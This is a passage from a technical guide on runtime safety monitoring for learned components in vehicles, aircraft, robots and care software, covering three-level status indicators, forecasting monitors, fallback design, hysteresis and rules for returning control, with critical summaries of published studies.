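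Ríos Insua and colleagues tested a simplified version on a simulated road with rocks and puddles. In 1,000 trips of 1,000 road cells each, the car drove itself most of the time, and most trips included a skid or a crash. Every crash happened while a distracted driver was in control. When the researchers made the car slower to signal for the driver to take over and quicker to take control back, skids and crashes became less common. A more sensitive warning can therefore reduce safety if the fallback performs worse than the system it replaces.

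The simulation's assumptions largely produce this result, though. In automated mode the car detects every rock three cells ahead, moves at most three cells per step and changes speed immediately, so it cannot hit one. A distracted driver notices rocks two cells ahead, may be travelling at four cells per step and reacts one step late. The trips illustrate the dilemma of handing control to someone who isn't paying attention, but they cannot show how often the automation would crash with imperfect sensors. Ríos Insua and colleagues also set the warning limits by hand and leave choosing better ones to future work.

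### Forecasting the safety metric

Leaving the ODD does not always cause harm. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* therefore predicts the dangerous outcome itself. In its main case study, a neural network steers an aircraft along a runway by camera, and the aircraft has to stay within 5 metres of the centreline. The safety metric is

y = |distance from the centreline| − 5

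so a value of zero or more is a violation. A second metric does the same for the aircraft's heading, with a limit of 5 degrees.

Every second, a forecasting model receives the last nine seconds of the metric and of the steering network's outputs, along with fixed facts such as the time of day and the cloud cover. It doesn't need the network's training data or internal values, which a supplier may not disclose. It predicts a range of values for each of the next three seconds, which the researchers take as the minimum time a person needs to react. The monitor raises an alarm if a chosen value in that range, such as the median or the 99.5% quantile, reaches zero at any point. The median is the middle forecast, and the 99.5% quantile is a pessimistic one that the true value should exceed only once in 200 cases.

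The researchers simulated 1,996 taxi runs, averaging 200 seconds each, and compared four forecasting models. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network for time series, performed best. The table gives its average results over 30 rounds of training.

| Requirement | Forecast used | Violations missed | False alarms | Alarms that were right | Violations predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Median | 729 | 348 | 99.3% | 98.5% |
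| Distance | 99.5% quantile | 17 | 4,026 | 92.4% | Nearly 100% |
| Heading | Median | 867 | 345 | 80.4% | 61.8% |
| Heading | 99.5% quantile | 154 | 4,809 | 30.8% | 93.2% |

For heading, the pessimistic forecast catches 713 more violations but raises 4,464 more false alarms, or about six for each extra violation caught. A competing model that does not receive the steering network's outputs raises 13,203 false alarms at the same quantile and still misses more violations. This suggests that the outputs help forecast violations, although the two models also differ in other ways.

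The study uses a single alarm, but a designer could get three levels from two quantiles. The status would be red if the median forecast reaches the limit, amber if only the pessimistic forecast does, and green otherwise. For heading, about 80% of red alarms and 14% of amber ones would be right. Under the earlier cost model, which used invented costs, amber was the best choice between 0.6% and 22.5%, so the 14% would fall within the amber range and the 80% above it, where red is best. The restriction would have to take effect within three seconds, which is enough time to brake but perhaps not to hand control to a crew member busy with a checklist.

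The distance results probably make the monitor look better than it is. In many runs, the network kept following an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real centreline. Once the aircraft is over the limit, it is easy to predict that it will still be there three seconds later. An assessor should check how many violations the monitor predicted before they began. The monitor was also tested on the final part of each run after training on the earlier parts, so the results don't show how well it performs on a new run.

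The monitor also needs the aircraft's true distance from the centreline, which the study obtains from positioning data. The method therefore suits an aircraft with a reliable independent measurement of this kind, but not the car with the sign reader, which has no such measurement.

The second case study, a simulated car that keeps its lane, had only 175 episodes, averaging 17.5 seconds each. At the 99.5% quantile, the same model missed about 2 of roughly 147 violations and raised 97 false alarms.

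### Correcting forecasts during operation

A forecasting model can become unreliable in new conditions, just like the component it monitors. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) addresses this with adaptive conformal prediction, which uses the errors of recent forecasts to correct new ones. The monitor predicts the margin by which the system will avoid violating a formal safety rule. When the forecast period ends, it measures the actual margin and records how far it differed from the prediction.

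Suppose an aircraft's real margin was more than 0.8 metres smaller than predicted in only 5 of the last 100 forecasts. The monitor can subtract 0.8 metres from each new forecast and raise an alarm if the result is zero or less. If fog makes the forecasts less accurate, the correction grows. But the monitor has to wait three seconds to check a three-second forecast, so the correction is always a little out of date and may be too small just after a sudden change.

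*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) starts from recorded failures instead. Its monitor predicts the aircraft's state, compares it with stored states from just before past failures, and aims to warn 0.25 seconds before a failure. The researchers trained it on ten datasets of 50 unsafe flights each and tested it on 500 simulated flights. A version that used the predicted value of the critical flight quantity did better than one that used the current value, which supports forecasting over a simple threshold. A quarter of a second is long enough for an automatic recovery but not for a person to respond. Fifty failures per dataset allow a comparison in steps of about 2% at best, too coarse to support a claim that the monitor misses only one failure in 1,000.

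## Assigning supervision, degraded operation and fallback to the levels

A status changes nothing by itself, so the designer has to decide beforehand what the machine and its supervisor will do at each level. The table shows these decisions for the car with the sign reader, using invented numbers. At green, the driver may read or work but has to stay able to take over.

| | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
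| Machine | Drives at any legal speed | Caps its speed at 80 km/h and compares signs with the map | Ignores the sign reader, slows to 60 km/h and asks the driver to take over |
| Supervisor | Driver stays awake and in the seat; engineers check a sample of drives every week | Driver puts other work aside and watches the road | Driver takes over |
| Authority | The car drives; the driver may take over at any time | The driver may take over, but cannot lift the cap while the car drives | The car keeps control until the driver confirms the takeover |
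| Deadline | A new status every half second | Cap reached within 10 seconds; car leaves the motorway after 20 minutes at amber | Takeover within 10 seconds, or the car pulls on to the hard shoulder |
| Record | Status, software version and one image a minute | Reason for the change and all images from the previous 30 seconds | The same, plus the time of the request and the driver's response |

A system showing green still needs supervision because the status can be wrong. For example, a status based on the landing monitors that Dario and colleagues tested would often have stayed green while a frosted blur caused errors. Engineers may find such errors during the weekly check, and a driver who must always watch the road can catch some of them immediately.

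Amber has to change how the car drives. A designer can test this by unplugging the lamp and setting the status to amber. The car should still slow to 80 km/h. The deadline for reaching that speed also matters, because a car that slows evenly from 130 to 80 km/h in 10 seconds travels about 290 metres above the cap. Test drives at up to 80 km/h provide no evidence about that stretch, so the safety case has to cover it separately, or the car has to brake harder.

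At red, the car keeps control until the driver confirms the takeover, because otherwise nobody would be driving. The record has to include images from before the status change, since those images caused it.

### Normal, slow and halt on the runway

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft taxiing demonstrator with three similar commands. Collins Aerospace developed the demonstrator, which uses Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota in a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. A neural network estimates the position of the centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steers by this estimate. The safety architecture has to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway while avoiding unnecessary stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft is a hazard.

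Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the neural network. The satellite monitor is the preferred source and adds up the aircraft's velocity over time. The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection, and is used when the satellite signal is missing or has the larger error. The inertial monitor works from measured acceleration and is used only when the other two are unavailable.

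This order makes sense because errors accumulate at different rates. A constant error of 0.05 metres per second in the sideways velocity puts the satellite monitor's position wrong by 3 metres after a minute. The inertial monitor integrates acceleration twice to get position, so a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared grows to 18 metres in the same time. The vision monitor detects the line directly, so the system uses its estimate to reset the satellite monitor's position. The inertial monitor starts from the best estimate available from the other two.

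A monitor selector continually selects the estimate with the highest confidence and passes it to the contingency manager, which commands normal, slow or halt. The command depends on where the aircraft is now and where it would come to rest. An aircraft heading 5 degrees away from the centreline and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared needs 33 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and drifts another 2.9 metres sideways as it does. From 5 metres per second it needs 8 metres and drifts 0.7 metres. If the aircraft has to stay within 5 metres of the centreline, the manager must therefore command a halt by the time it is 2.1 metres from the line at the higher speed, or 4.3 metres at the lower one.

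Slowing down therefore gives the aircraft more room before it has to halt. Cofer adds that it gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitor time to become less uncertain. If the paint is worn for 50 metres and the satellite signal is poor, an aircraft with only two commands might stop there, while one that slows can reach the next clear stretch of paint and carry on. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, and the system uses its result to let the aircraft recover from a temporary slow or halt.

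To test the architecture, the engineers deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and tested at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. Cofer reports that the monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. The presentation gives no success rate, number of runs or count of unnecessary stops. The tests support the claim that the architecture can keep the aircraft safe when a network is badly trained, but they do not measure how reliably it does so or how many runway stops the slow command avoids.

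The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the software follows them. That proof can't show that the monitors' confidence values are right. If the satellite monitor places the aircraft 0.5 ± 0.5 metres from the line and the vision monitor places it 4 ± 1 metres away, a selector that always takes the more confident estimate would discard the vision monitor's warning. Since the two ranges do not overlap, at least one monitor must be wrong, and a cautious designer would have the system slow the aircraft until they agree.

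### Choosing an amber action

Lower speed suits the taxiing aircraft, but different restrictions may suit other failures. The table applies six restrictions to the sign reader in fog.

| Amber action | Example | Condition for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Lower speed | Drive at no more than 80 km/h | More images of each sign reduce the mistakes |
| Larger margins | Drive 20 km/h below the limit that the reader reports | The mistakes are small |
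| Narrower task | Use only roads whose limits are on the map | The car can complete or leave its route on such roads |
| Second sensor | Receive the limit by radio from the roadside | Fog does not affect the radio |
| Human confirmation | Ask the driver to confirm each new limit | The driver has seen the sign and has time to answer |
| Another network | Use a sign reader trained on foggy images | Tests show that it works better in this fog |

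The conditions matter more than the labels. A margin of 20 km/h is enough if the system misreads a 100 km/h sign as 120, but not if it misreads a 30 km/h sign as 80. Human confirmation is reasonable for a scan that can wait an hour, but a driver who has to confirm every sign may start to agree without looking.

Racing provides an example of larger margins. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister et al., 2026) describes the software a team from the Technical University of Munich used to win a four-car race in Abu Dhabi in April 2024. The software divides the track into cells and stores a grip multiplier for each. It can use a lower multiplier away from the usual racing line, where the team has less data and debris may collect. A multiplier of 0.8 reduces the permitted cornering acceleration by 20%, which lowers the speed in a given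 bend by about 11%. This margin allows for uncertainty about the track, but a designer could use the same method when a learned component becomes less certain.

Satellite reception was poor on several parts of the circuit, so the car's software also found its position by matching radar and lidar (laser distance) measurements to a stored map of the track. Hoffmann and colleagues found this about as accurate as corrected satellite positions, and it let them complete test runs that would otherwise have ended in a stop. If a second sensor is this accurate, the designer may not need to add a speed cap.

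### NASA's second network

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, NASA Ames Research Center, 2024) applies the last option in the table to an aircraft that has to follow a runway centreline. Two trained networks estimate the aircraft's distance and heading from the images of a camera on its wing. If the active network fails a requirement, the monitor checks whether the other is suitable for the current conditions. If it is, the system switches to that network. Otherwise, it goes to the assured fallback.

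The researchers first used the flight simulator X-Plane to find the conditions in which each network works. One run down the runway takes about three minutes, which is too slow to try every combination of conditions, so they used a statistical model to choose the most informative runs, particularly those near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. They then turned the results into rules for the monitor.

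A weaker network can be useful when the lens is dirty. One network performed very well overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image, so the monitor switches to a second network when it detects dirt there. The second network performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. In a three-level design, the status should probably be amber after this switch, because the aircraft is relying on the weaker network.

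Other rules allow the tracking system to operate only on approved runways and only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. The network that the researchers tested at different times of day had learned only from 9 a.m. images, and it practically stopped working when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway in the afternoon. A second network trained on the same images might fail in the same way, so it is safer to ban operation outside these hours than to switch networks. But the 2:30 p.m. limit seems too late, because the researchers report that performance drops after 2 p.m.

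He and Schumann treat the monitor's result as assurance that the chosen network performs safely, although the network itself has no such assurance. That assurance can be no better than the simulated runs on which the rules are based. The published results map each network's performance but do not include a success rate for an aircraft that switches between them. *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning monitors that take context into account. Learning the monitor could reduce the work of writing rules by hand, but it would add another learned component that needs checking.

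### Choosing a red action

At red, a backup controller suits machines that cannot stop, such as aircraft in flight. A human takeover needs no second controller, but it takes time and an attentive person. A controlled stop can bring the machine to a safe place, as long as it can still sense and steer. An immediate stop needs the least working equipment but gives the least control over where the machine ends up.

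A design can combine several of these. In *ASTM F3269*, a paper on the run-time assurance standard they helped to revise, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021) describe a learned autopilot with two fallbacks. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, an assured recovery function takes over. The pilot is the second fallback and can disengage the autopilot or take the controls directly. In their example of an unmanned cargo aircraft, the response is harsher, and the system ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area. This is defensible only because the aircraft flies over unpopulated land, so bringing it down early is less dangerous than letting it reach a town.

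The Munich racing car has three kinds of stop. Each module of its software reports one of the four ROS levels, and a supervising program chooses the response based on which module reported and at what level. The last column of the table follows from what each kind of stop involves.

| Response | What the car does | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Safe stop | Slows to a stop while it keeps replanning its path | Sensing, planning and control |
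| Emergency stop | Follows the last safe emergency path and stops as fast as possible | Position measurement and control |
| Hard emergency | Applies all brakes and sets the steering straight | Brakes and steering |

The planner calculates an emergency path alongside the normal one during the race, so the car can still make an emergency stop if the planner fails. However, the emergency path soon goes out of date. At the car's top speed of about 70 metres per second, the car travels 35 metres in the half second after a path is calculated, and the other cars move as well.

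The hard emergency relies on very little, but it can take the car far off its line. If the car could brake at 20 metres per second squared all the way from top speed, it would need about 123 metres to stop. On a bend with a radius of 300 metres, a car that goes straight for that distance ends up about 24 metres outside its original line. That may be acceptable on a racetrack with a wide run-off area, but on a public road it could put the car into oncoming traffic. The supervising program should therefore choose the mildest stop that does not rely on the failed part.

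These responses cover faults in any module, and most of the modules are not learned. They also depend on the module reporting a fault, but a module can make a wrong prediction while its diagnostics read Ok. In an earlier event of the same competition, the Munich car hit an opponent that braked sooner than the software had predicted, and Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the crash to this error. They do not report how often each stop occurred or whether it ended safely, so the design is a good model for ordering the stops but offers little evidence about their reliability.

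### A fallback that works when needed

The fallback has to be possible when the status turns red. Wherever the complex function (here, the learned component) may operate, Nagarajan and colleagues require both a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function to fall back on that can keep the whole system safe. If either is missing, the designer has to build it or forbid the learned component from operating there. The recovery function may perform less well than the learned component, as long as it is safe.

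For a car, this can limit the speed even at green. Let d be the distance at which the backup's sensor detects a stopped vehicle, t the delay before the brakes act, v the speed and a the braking rate. The car can stop in time only if

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

With d = 80 metres, t = 0.5 seconds and a = 6 metres per second squared, the highest permissible speed is about 101 km/h. If fog reduces d to 40 metres, the limit falls to about 69 km/h. The 80 km/h cap in the action table would then be low enough for the sign reader but too high for the fallback, so the designer has to use the lower limit.

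The same reasoning applies to the threshold for red. Nagarajan and colleagues say it must account for the recovery function's ability to return the system to a safe state or keep it in one. They also recommend that the monitor check whether the recovery functions are available before it chooses one. It makes sense to check availability continuously. If the sensor needed for the hard-shoulder stop fails while the sign reader is healthy, the car should restrict its operation or stop while it can still do so safely. If it waited until the sign reader also failed, it would have no proper fallback.

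The fallback also has to be independent of the component it replaces. Suppose the sign reader becomes unfit on 1 trip in 1,000 and the fallback is unavailable on 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen on about 1 trip in a million. But if 10% of the sign reader's failures have a cause that also disables the fallback, such as a dirty camera window, both happen on about 1 trip in 10,000, or about 100 times as often.

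Shared weaknesses are easy to overlook. The two NASA networks use the same camera images, so a completely covered lens would blind both. The taxiing aircraft's vision monitor uses a conventional algorithm, but low sun could still cause errors in both the monitor and the network. Fog in the car's camera images affects both the sign reader and a remote driver who sees the road through that camera. Different software therefore helps against software errors, but a different sensor is needed when a sensor fails or is blinded.

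Because bad data can also spread a failure, the standard requires designers to protect the monitor, the switch and the fallback from corruption by unchecked data, including the learned component's output. These parts must have the assurance level that the function itself requires, which is the highest level if a wrong steering command could cause a catastrophe.

### Lower goals and lower autonomy in care

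Two proposals from 2026 apply graded responses to care. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, designed a gate for software that looks after elderly residents, for example by reminding them to take medicine. The gate calculates a risk index from the software's recent interactions with the resident:

index = min(1, P × S / T)

P = 0.1 × e^(0.15n)

Here n is the number of recent prompts. S rises when the resident answers slowly, refuses or gives up on a task. T represents the resident's remaining trust, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the software takes risky actions.

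Below 0.6, the software continues its task, although an unexpected observation can make it more cautious. From 0.6, it interrupts the task or weakens its goal, for example by asking a caregiver to step in instead of repeating the reminder. At the critical threshold (0.8 in some of the simulations), it gives up the goal and a human takes over. The table of actions for elderly care lists a call to the emergency services at this threshold.

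In the paper's example, a resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a prompt instead of the expected 5. The index is 0.27 after two unanswered prompts and 0.56 after five, which is still below the first threshold. If the other values stayed the same, the index would reach 0.65 after six prompts and 0.87 after eight, which would be far too slow if the resident has fallen. When help arrives depends largely on the index's growth rate. The paper recommends a faster rate for life-critical uses, which would bring the index to 0.92 after five prompts.

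The index also measures friction between the resident and the software more directly than it measures danger. It would stay low for a cooperative resident who promptly takes the wrong medicine, so the designer would need separate checks for medical risks.

Almohammadi and colleagues tested the gate in 100 simulated runs of 100 steps each. When the sensor froze, none of the runs with the gate failed silently, while 96% of runs with a sensor-based baseline did. The gate intervened after an average of 4.1 steps, compared with 72 for the baseline. The baseline was at a disadvantage in this test because a frozen sensor disables its main source of evidence. The most relevant result for amber is that the average cost of intervention rose by 30% when the researchers skipped goal weakening and escalated directly. The events and costs were artificial, and the researchers have not tested the gate with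 residents or caregivers, or on data from a working care system.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a supervisor for software that coordinates hospital work, such as finding a nursing facility for a patient who is ready to leave. A language model drafts each action, and separate software with fixed rules checks it. The system has three levels of autonomy. At Level 2 it may carry out defined, low-risk administrative tasks itself. At Level 1 a person must approve each action, and at Level 0 it only prepares drafts.

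A circuit breaker lowers the level after warning signs such as near misses, delays or unequal results between groups of patients, and sends the remaining work to people. It also responds to abnormal agreement between the language model and the checker, because a checker that approves everything may have stopped working properly. Overdue tasks and failed deliveries can stop an action already under way, while slower trends can only lower the level. On a three-level indicator, Level 2 would be green, Level 1 amber and Level 0 red. A new system starts at Level 0 and must qualify for more autonomy, so a low level does not always mean that performance has declined.

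The record for each action contains the evidence, the rules and their versions, the alternatives considered, the verdict and the people who confirmed it. Each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry, so an auditor can detect later changes. If the system cannot write this record or verify its rules, it authorises no action. This prevents unchecked actions, but a failure of the supervisor can delay a patient's discharge.

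Wu and colleagues tested the checker on past and synthetic patient data by inserting five kinds of fault into proposed actions, including invented policy numbers and outdated patient information. The checks caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in synthetic records and 87.4% of 500 in records from a hospital database. However, no action in the tests reached approval, partly because required forms were missing from the data, so the results do not show whether the system would let sound actions through.

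The circuit breaker acted in less than a thousandth of a second on the test bench, but the researchers have not tested its triggers in live operation. The connection that would write to commercial hospital records does not exist yet. The researchers do not claim clinical benefit, and they plan a trial at Duke Health in which hospital units would start at Level 0 and move to Level 1. Three of the five authors are named as inventors on a related patent application.

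The trial could also measure how much work a downgrade creates. If the system normally completes 120 tasks a day by itself and each review takes five minutes, a drop from Level 2 to Level 1 adds ten hours of review a day. The hospital needs staff available for those hours before it allows Level 2, or patients will wait whenever the circuit breaker trips.

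## Setting the rules for moving between levels

After fixing the actions for each level, the designer has to decide when the machine changes level. The table gives possible rules for the car with the sign reader, using the percentages from the sample definition of amber. "Average" means the sign reader's estimated accuracy over the last 10 seconds.

| Change | Condition | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
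| Green to amber | Average below 98% | The car |
| Amber to red | Average below 90%, or the time limit for amber runs out | The car |
| Green to red | Average below 90%, or a sudden fault such as a dead camera | The car, without a stop at amber |
| Amber to green | Average of at least 99% for a full minute, and no fault awaiting inspection | The car |
| Red to amber | The cause has gone and the reader passes a check | The driver, or a technician after an inspection |
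| Red to green | Never | Nobody |

The rules for moving back toward green are much stricter because a needless move to amber delays the trip, while a premature return to green leaves an unfit reader in full use. A reader that has been at red must go through amber, where it has to perform well under the speed cap before it can return to green.

### Flicker near a threshold

In patchy fog, the estimate may hover around 98%. With a single threshold at 98%, the car would repeatedly brake to 80 km/h and speed up again. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* describes the same problem in safety filters, which can switch on and off rapidly near a boundary and wear out the motors.

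The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter threshold for returning to a better level than for leaving it. The table compares three rules on the same readings, taken ten seconds apart.

| Time | Average | One threshold at 98% | Leave at 98%, return at 99% | The same, plus a full minute at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 98.4% | Green | Green | Green |
| 10 s | 97.8% | Amber | Amber | Amber |
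| 20 s | 98.2% | Green | Amber | Amber |
| 30 s | 97.7% | Amber | Amber | Amber |
| 40 s | 98.3% | Green | Amber | Amber |
| 50 s | 97.9% | Amber | Amber | Amber |
| 60 s | 98.6% | Green | Amber | Amber |
| 70 s | 99.2% | Green | Green | Amber |
| 80 s | 99.3% | Green | Green | Amber |

The single threshold produces six changes of level, hysteresis produces two, and the last rule produces one. Under the last rule, the car returns to green at 130 seconds if the average stays at 99% or more.

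*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a hysteresis band can guarantee a minimum time between switches. A score that changes by at most r per second takes at least h/r seconds to cross a band of width h. This guarantees almost nothing for the sign reader. At ten images a second, its average covers 100 images, so one very bad image can move the average by a whole point, the full width of the band. The designer therefore also needs the separate minute.

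A minimum time also prevents a subtler problem. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable. Each controller may briefly enlarge an error before reducing it, and rapid switching can repeat the first part without ever reaching the second. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) calculates how many steps each controller must stay in charge to keep the error bounded:

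τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

κ limits how much a controller may enlarge an error at first, and ρ is the factor by which that limit shrinks at each step. With κ = 3 and ρ = 0.9, each controller must stay in use for at least 11 steps. A status indicator should apply this minimum only to moves to a better level, because otherwise a reader that failed just after returning to green would have to stay green until the minimum time had passed.

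### The price of waiting

The designer can also require several bad readings before the status gets worse. Suppose 1 frame in 100 from a taxiing aircraft's camera gives a false alarm. Successive frames are not independent, because glare that spoils one usually spoils the next. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, three in a row occur about once in 400 sequences, compared with about once in a million if frames were independent.

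At 10 frames a second, three frames take 0.3 seconds, during which an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots travels about 4 metres. The rule can also delay detecting real faults. If a fault shows up in 90% of frames, independently, the first three frames are all bad only 73% of the time. If the rule instead requires three bad frames out of five, the first five frames meet it 99% of the time, but this can take half a second. The rover developer's three-second gyroscope check failed for a similar reason.

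Smoothing the readings involves the same compromise. The robot in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* estimates how sharply its path bends from a window of waypoints. Using five waypoints on either side tracked the bends closely but let noise trigger needless interventions. Using thirty filtered out the noise but could underestimate a sharp bend. The researchers used thirty on the real robot, accepting some risk of missing a bend in exchange for fewer false alarms.

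### Fitting the fallback into the time before harm

Any such delay is acceptable only if the fallback can still finish in time:

detection + decision + handover + completion of the fallback ≤ time before harm

Suppose the sign reader's accuracy suddenly drops from 100% to 50%. The 10-second average then takes 2 seconds to fall to 90%. If the decision takes 0.5 seconds, a driver who was reading needs 10 seconds to take over, and slowing the car takes another 6, the total is 18.5 seconds. If a misread sign could cause harm after 20 seconds, going straight to red is just fast enough.

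If a fault appears only 20 seconds before harm, the car must skip amber and go straight to red, because going through amber would take too long. Suppose the driver needs 10 seconds at amber to put a book away and understand the traffic, then 3 seconds to take over at red and 6 to slow the car. Amber must then begin at least 19 seconds before harm. Detection and decision add 2.5 seconds, so the fault would have to appear at least 21.5 seconds before harm, or 645 metres ahead at 108 km/h.

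If a failure could cause harm after 10 seconds, a human would not have enough time to take over, but the car could slow down by itself in 8.5 seconds. If it could cause harm after 5 seconds, there would not be enough time for either. The car then has to drive more slowly before anything goes wrong, or stay out of places where such a failure is possible.

A monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the system is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. If the monitor waits until the next state would be unsafe, it may be too late. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows this in its smallest example, where the untrusted controller moves the system from one safe state to another from which both controllers lead to a crash. Looking further ahead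 doesn't solve the problem in general, because a crash can already be unavoidable but still lie beyond the look-ahead.

Miller and colleagues also trained a neural network to choose when to switch. In three cruise-control set-ups, it left the untrusted controller in charge for 54% to 72% of the time without a violation. A method that calculates all reachable states used that controller for only 12% to 19% of the time, and broke the distance rule in one set-up. In a scenario with an obstacle, however, the reachability method used the untrusted controller more than the network did. The network had no violations in 100 random trials per scenario, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The paper's safety proof covers an optimal switching policy, and training does not ensure that the network has learned one.

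A more common approach is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) bases this margin on the system's maximum rate of change and the length of a time step. For a robot that moves at up to 1 metre per second and checks its position every 0.05 seconds, the margin is 5 centimetres.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction* shows that such a calculation can badly underestimate the margin a real machine needs. Its robot has to stay within 1 metre of its path. The monitor predicts where the current command will take the robot and switches to a backup if no backup could recover from there. In 4,000 simulated runs with an idealised model, looking ahead by one step of 0.05 seconds was enough. The researchers then deliberately caused faults while the real robot drove in circles. The table totals their results across three backup arrangements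 and three curvatures.

| Look-ahead | Interventions | Violations | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The real robot needed 15 times the look-ahead that had worked in the idealised simulation, which left out effects such as wheel slip and slow motors. All three violations at 0.5 seconds occurred in the arrangement with two backups, when the monitor switched directly to the faster one. A designer should therefore measure the timing on the real machine, separately for each change of level.

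### Returning control to the learned component

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) noted in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup in the traditional Simplex design stays in control permanently once it takes over. They found relatively little research on switching back. Their design returns control to the network and can also retrain it after its mistakes while the system runs, although the retrained version would be untested.

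The simplest rule for switching back from the backup is a fixed wait. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, used one for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They simulated the backup from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. Among the states from which it could recover safely, the slowest recovery took 12.45 seconds, so they made the robot wait that long before every switch back.

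In simulation, on a track with square corners, a deliberately undertrained network strayed up to 2.75 metres on its own and up to 0.94 metres with the backup. But the wait removed nearly all the benefit of a good network. The fully trained network averaged 0.73 metres per second on its own and 0.49 with the backup available, about the same as the backup alone. At the backup's top speed of 0.5 metres per second, the wait took up about 6 metres of track, and the straights were only 7.5 to 10 metres long. On a gently curving track, where the backup was hardly needed, the network kept its speed.

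*Context-dependent Runtime Construction*, which shares its first two authors with that paper, replaces the wait with a measurement, returning control to the learned controller once the robot's position and heading are close enough to the path. The robot was tested on an urban track, using a network trained to copy a human driver. Jumps in the path triggered the backup at the start and end of the track. Elsewhere, the backup took control three times in three runs, for 1.05 seconds at most, and the largest deviation was 0.41 metres. The two papers used different robots and backups, so their results can't be compared directly, but these three short runs show that a return need not take 12 seconds.

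The researchers also tried different amounts of extra hysteresis and found no systematic effect, probably because the robot already switched to the backup when it was far from the path and switched back when it was close. Hysteresis helps when the two thresholds would otherwise be near each other.

Both methods check that the robot has recovered, but neither checks that the learned controller is fit to take over again. If a fault is still present, the robot will return to its path, hand control back to the faulty controller and leave the path again. A status indicator therefore needs to move to a better level only when the machine is stable and there is evidence that the cause of the problem has gone.

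### Latched faults and repeated ambers

A latched fault keeps the status from improving until somebody has inspected the machine. A camera knocked out of alignment needs a latch, because it may work well on a straight road and fail in the next bend. A red status that nobody can explain needs one too. Fog doesn't, because the car can measure that the air has cleared. The latch has to stay set when the car is switched off, or a driver could clear it by restarting the car.

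Each false alarm that causes a latch requires an inspection. Even with independent frames, the three-frame rule would raise a false alarm about once in 28 hours of driving, or nearly 30 times a day across a fleet of 100 cars that each drive 8 hours a day. The car should therefore run a second check first, such as comparing the camera's view with the map, and latch only if that check fails or is inconclusive.

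The driver is a poor choice to clear a latch because he or she wants to get home and usually can't test a camera. A technician should clear it after finding the cause, and engineers should approve any change to the software. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls for a named owner for each escalation. In its scheme, breaching a hard threshold narrows the permitted actions, persistent breaches bring in a conservative policy, and sustained high risk requires a human to authorise actions. The system logs its state, the trigger, the action and the reason each time. The paper is conceptual and does not test these rules.

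Even after the learned component has recovered, the machine may be unable to resume its task. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a failure can leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. If a gripper has closed without securing a cup, a robot that resumes after a stop may carry on to the sink without it. Similarly, a car on the hard shoulder may not know the current speed limit because it ignored its sign reader at red, and its old plan did not include joining fast traffic from a standstill. Before setting off, it needs to establish the limit, make a new plan and check that a fallback is available.

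Brief ambers can also hide a fault that no single one reveals. If a loose connector causes six ambers of 70 seconds in an hour, each one clears correctly, and together they last only 7 minutes, so the 20-minute limit on amber never applies. Dai and colleagues treat repeated automatic repairs as a warning that can narrow the permitted actions or lead to a human review, and repeated ambers deserve the same treatment.

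After the third amber in an hour, for example, the car could stay at amber for the rest of the trip and request an inspection. If a healthy car shows amber at random, once every two hours on average, it has about a 1.4% chance of showing it three or more times in a given hour. Patchy fog would make this more likely, so the car should count ambers separately by cause. The cause may also lie outside the learned component. One of the brief interventions on the real robot happened because the route-planning software produced a sudden jump in the path's curvature.

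## Showing the status to the people in charge

Some actions at amber and red depend on a person. In the car with the sign reader, the driver has to put other work aside at amber and take over at red. Whether drivers do this depends largely on how often earlier alerts were real.

### Why people stop answering a sensitive alarm

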